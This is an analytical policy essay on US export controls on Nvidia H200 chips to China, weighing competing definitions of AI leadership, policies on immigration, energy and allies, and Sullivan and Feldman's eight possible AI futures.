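Suppose Nvidia asks to sell a Chinese cloud company 600,000 H200s, the number waiting in Hong Kong. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold in 2026 and Chinese companies hold about a tenth of it, they have the equivalent of roughly 5.6 million H100s. The sale would increase Chinese companies' capacity by about 11 percent, or roughly a month of growth at 3.3-fold a year.

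An official who wants a lasting lead in frontier models should refuse to allow more chip sales to China. More chips would let Chinese developers run more experiments and train larger models. A month of extra computing power won't necessarily shorten China's lag by a month, but the lag is only about three months, so even a smaller effect would matter. Senator Pete Ricketts used this reasoning in December 2025, when he and five colleagues introduced a bill to block sales of more powerful chips for at least 30 months. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that he attributed America's lead largely to its "dominance of global compute power".

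An official who wants market share could approve the sale, because Chinese developers who used the chips would keep writing software for Nvidia's system. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that H200 exports would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Huang has called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). But Beijing has held back most of the chips Washington approved, so it can let in enough to relieve a shortage while still protecting Chinese chipmakers. The United States would then give up part of its lead in compute without gaining much lasting market share.

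The sale is secondary for someone who mainly wants Americans to use more AI, unless the same chips could otherwise go to American hospitals, universities or cloud companies. Nvidia has a backlog of orders for newer chips such as Vera Rubin, but CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that H200 exports don't significantly reduce the supply of those newer chips because the two products have separate supply chains. If that is right, refusing the sale would do little for American users.

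If the goal is military superiority, who buys the chips matters more than how many are sold. A few hundred chips in a military laboratory could matter more than thousands used to recommend videos. An official with this goal might approve a closely monitored sale to an online retailer and refuse a much smaller one to a company that works for the PLA. The January rule excludes military users, but the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China, and that Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military companies.

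Carchidi and Soliman's definition, managing the whole chain, can't settle whether the US should sell H200 chips to China because it assigns no weights to the parts of the chain. Sales would help America's commercial position and might ease relations with Beijing, but they would weaken the technical lead and could create a military risk. BIS justified reviewing H200 sales case by case by the need to maintain America's "technological superiority", and the senators who wanted to stop such sales could have used the same phrase. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that licensing H200s while members of Congress pushed to restrict cloud access sent mixed signals.

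Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at the December hearing that the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He thereby rejected the White House's most measurable definition of success, but a licensing officer could not use his alternative, preserving American "sovereignty and dominance", to decide which chips to approve.

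### Slowing China or speeding its self-reliance

The controls have made advanced chips scarce in China. Chinese developers probably wouldn't have rented so much computing power abroad if they could have bought all the chips they wanted at home. It is less clear how much the scarcity slowed Chinese AI development, since the best Chinese models are only about three months behind the best US ones. The gap might be even smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

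Opponents of the controls argue that they encourage China to build its own industry. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have disrupted China's access to leading chips and clearly accelerated its drive for self-reliance, but have made limited progress towards constraining its AI and chip development. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of their home market for AI servers in 2026, while foreign suppliers' share falls from 34 to 21 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). But market share is an unreliable measure of progress, because if China blocked every foreign chip, its own companies would have the whole market however few chips they made.

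Beijing wanted self-reliance before the United States imposed the controls. In 2014 it announced that it would build a world-leading chip industry across the whole supply chain by 2030. Sullivan, who served in the administration that wrote the 2022 controls, argues that they can't have caused a policy that was already a top national priority. The controls could still have made that policy more urgent and given Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided.

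After Washington relaxed the controls, China raised security concerns about the H20 and held back most of the H200s. This is partial evidence that the controls were not the main reason for China's drive to make its own chips, since otherwise it should have welcomed American chips once it could get them. Selling chips to China therefore seems an unreliable way to stop it from developing its own. Critics of the controls can reply that the damage was already done, because Beijing had learned in 2022 that Washington could cut off its supply.

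Investors expected the November rule to have both effects. The day after BIS released it, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by up to 6.5 and 6.8 percent, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent.

This evidence suggests that the controls slow China's AI now but give its chip industry some momentum. A government that expects the next two years to be decisive should care most about the slowdown, while one that expects a contest of several decades should worry more about creating a competitor to Nvidia. Controls on chipmaking machines reduce this trade-off, because they limit what Chinese factories can produce even when demand for their chips is high. The worst combination for the United States would be to block finished chips while leaving the machines easy to buy. However, the Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* argues that the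 machine controls have seriously damaged American toolmakers.

### Policies beyond chips

The table below applies the same definitions to seven other areas of policy. An asterisk marks the policies that serve every definition.

| Policy | Lead in models | Use at home | Market share abroad | Military superiority | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight releases | Delay models near the frontier | Encourage cheap models | Encourage rivals to Chinese models | Restrict models useful for attacks | Unclear without weights |
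| Government spending | Research, compute and security at AI companies | Training and help for small firms | Loans for foreign buyers | Drones, secure networks and trials | Some of everything |
| Skilled immigration* | Researchers | Engineers who adapt AI for users | People who know foreign markets | Engineers for suppliers, with security checks | All of these |
| Energy* | Power for training | Affordable power for everyday use | Power for services sold abroad | Secure supplies and backup | All of these |
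| Safety testing before release | Short, unless the lead allows more | Enough for hospitals and banks to trust the model | To standards that foreign buyers accept | Tests against enemy deception | Unclear how much delay to accept |
| Allies | Match US controls on chips and tools | Keep chips and parts flowing | Buy American systems | Share technology and train together | All of these, despite conflicts |
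| Talks with Beijing | Prevent accidents without trading away chip controls | Keep minerals flowing | Seek access for American companies | Prevent and manage crises | Balance all these aims |

Expanding skilled immigration and the electricity supply are the safest policies for a government that hasn't settled on a definition. Sullivan notes that many engineers in key areas such as AI come from other countries, and wants to make it easier for them to come and stay. Some might steal secrets, but security checks on people in sensitive jobs would reduce that risk while letting the other engineers stay. More electricity would help developers train models and businesses use them. It would still be useful if a president later changed the definition, because a power station built for training can supply a hospital's AI instead.

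Basic research is a riskier choice. Sullivan wants to restore federal research spending to 1960s levels and thinks no other federal spending would bring a greater strategic return. Research spending suits the goal of leading in AI models better than the goal of wide use at home, which depends more on training and technical help.

Safety testing would help the US under almost every definition. Sullivan argues that it lets the country move faster, because officials and companies hesitate to adopt systems they don't trust. The argument is convincing for hospitals and foreign customers, but less so for a developer trying to stay three months ahead.

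The United States makes conflicting requests of its partners. It wants Singapore and Malaysia to build on American technology, but since November their companies have needed licences for advanced chips. American companies there can avoid the requirement if their suppliers file reports. This helps American cloud providers and may encourage local ones to look for another supplier. Military cooperation requires something different from partners. Sullivan describes AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom known mainly for submarines, as a way to develop and share military technology faster.

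Talks with Beijing about AI accidents are compatible with every definition. Trade negotiations are harder to keep separate from chip policy. In July 2025, BIS dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. In September 2026, Greer said that export controls related to national security were "off the table". An official focused on market share might welcome a deal that opened China to American chips, while one focused on a lead in models would see it as trading away that lead.

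### Eight possible worlds

A government can also choose policies based on the future it expects. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who previously built AI systems for the US government, ask three questions about that future in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). Will AI progress towards superintelligence or reach a plateau? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for rivals to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on applications while it waits to imitate? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

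| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach and secure the frontier first |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a large lead and earn trust |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Strengthen defences while staying at the frontier |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead well |
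| Five | Limited | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and spread AI early |
| Six | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into public benefits |
| Seven | Limited | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
| Eight | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted systems the standard choice for industry |

Sullivan and Feldman define success as stronger security, broadly shared prosperity and democratic values. A lead matters when it serves those ends, so the best kind of lead differs across the worlds they describe. A lead in models is most valuable in World One, while a lead in market share is most valuable in World Seven.

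In World One, whoever reaches superintelligence first could gain a lasting advantage. The government might need to launch something like a new Manhattan Project and use emergency powers to direct industry. It would have to choose between one central project, which would be easier to secure, and several competing laboratories, which might be faster. It would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them, refuse to sell the 600,000 H200s, and protect model weights from theft. It would also need to talk to Beijing about the risk of losing control of AI, although an agreement to slow down would be fragile because either side could gain so much by cheating.

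World Eight is the opposite on all three questions. In it, AI resembles earlier technologies, such as 5G mobile networks, whose value came from wide deployment. Copying soon erodes the profits from new models, so investors have less reason to fund huge training runs, and open models probably dominate. The government would concentrate on getting American and allied systems adopted before China could offer a cheap alternative. Selling the H200s would be much easier to justify, provided the buyer wasn't military.

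The evidence of late 2026 points to World Four, where the United States may reach superintelligence first but have only a short time before others follow. The answer to the first question leans towards World One, because AI progress shows no sign of a plateau and the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The answers to the other two questions are closer to World Eight, because Chinese developers match the best public models within about three months and the Chinese government has turned away good chips that a country racing at full speed would want.

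That judgement is tentative. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 70 percent chance that AI is heading for superintelligence, a 70 percent chance that copying is easy and a 60 percent chance that China isn't racing. If these are independent, World Four has a probability of only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29 percent. World Three is next at about 20 percent, and World One has about 8 percent. The example shows why Sullivan and Feldman want the government to test each policy against several worlds, especially the most dangerous, and to prefer reversible policies.

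The answers probably depend on each other. If Chinese leaders saw that superintelligence was close, they would probably start racing, and World Four would become World Three. Sullivan and Feldman recommend similar measures for both worlds, such as stronger cyber defences, safeguards against loss of control, and cooperation to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. A government could start on these while it was still unsure of China's intentions.

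In Worlds Three and Four, the usefulness of chip controls depends on why copying is easy. If Chinese developers catch up through distillation, theft or published methods, the controls can still buy time by limiting how many chips they have. If China can make enough good chips itself, Sullivan and Feldman think the controls become essentially useless. China still struggles to make enough, so the controls are worth enforcing for now. But the US government should track China's output of advanced chips and be ready to change the policy if it rises quickly.
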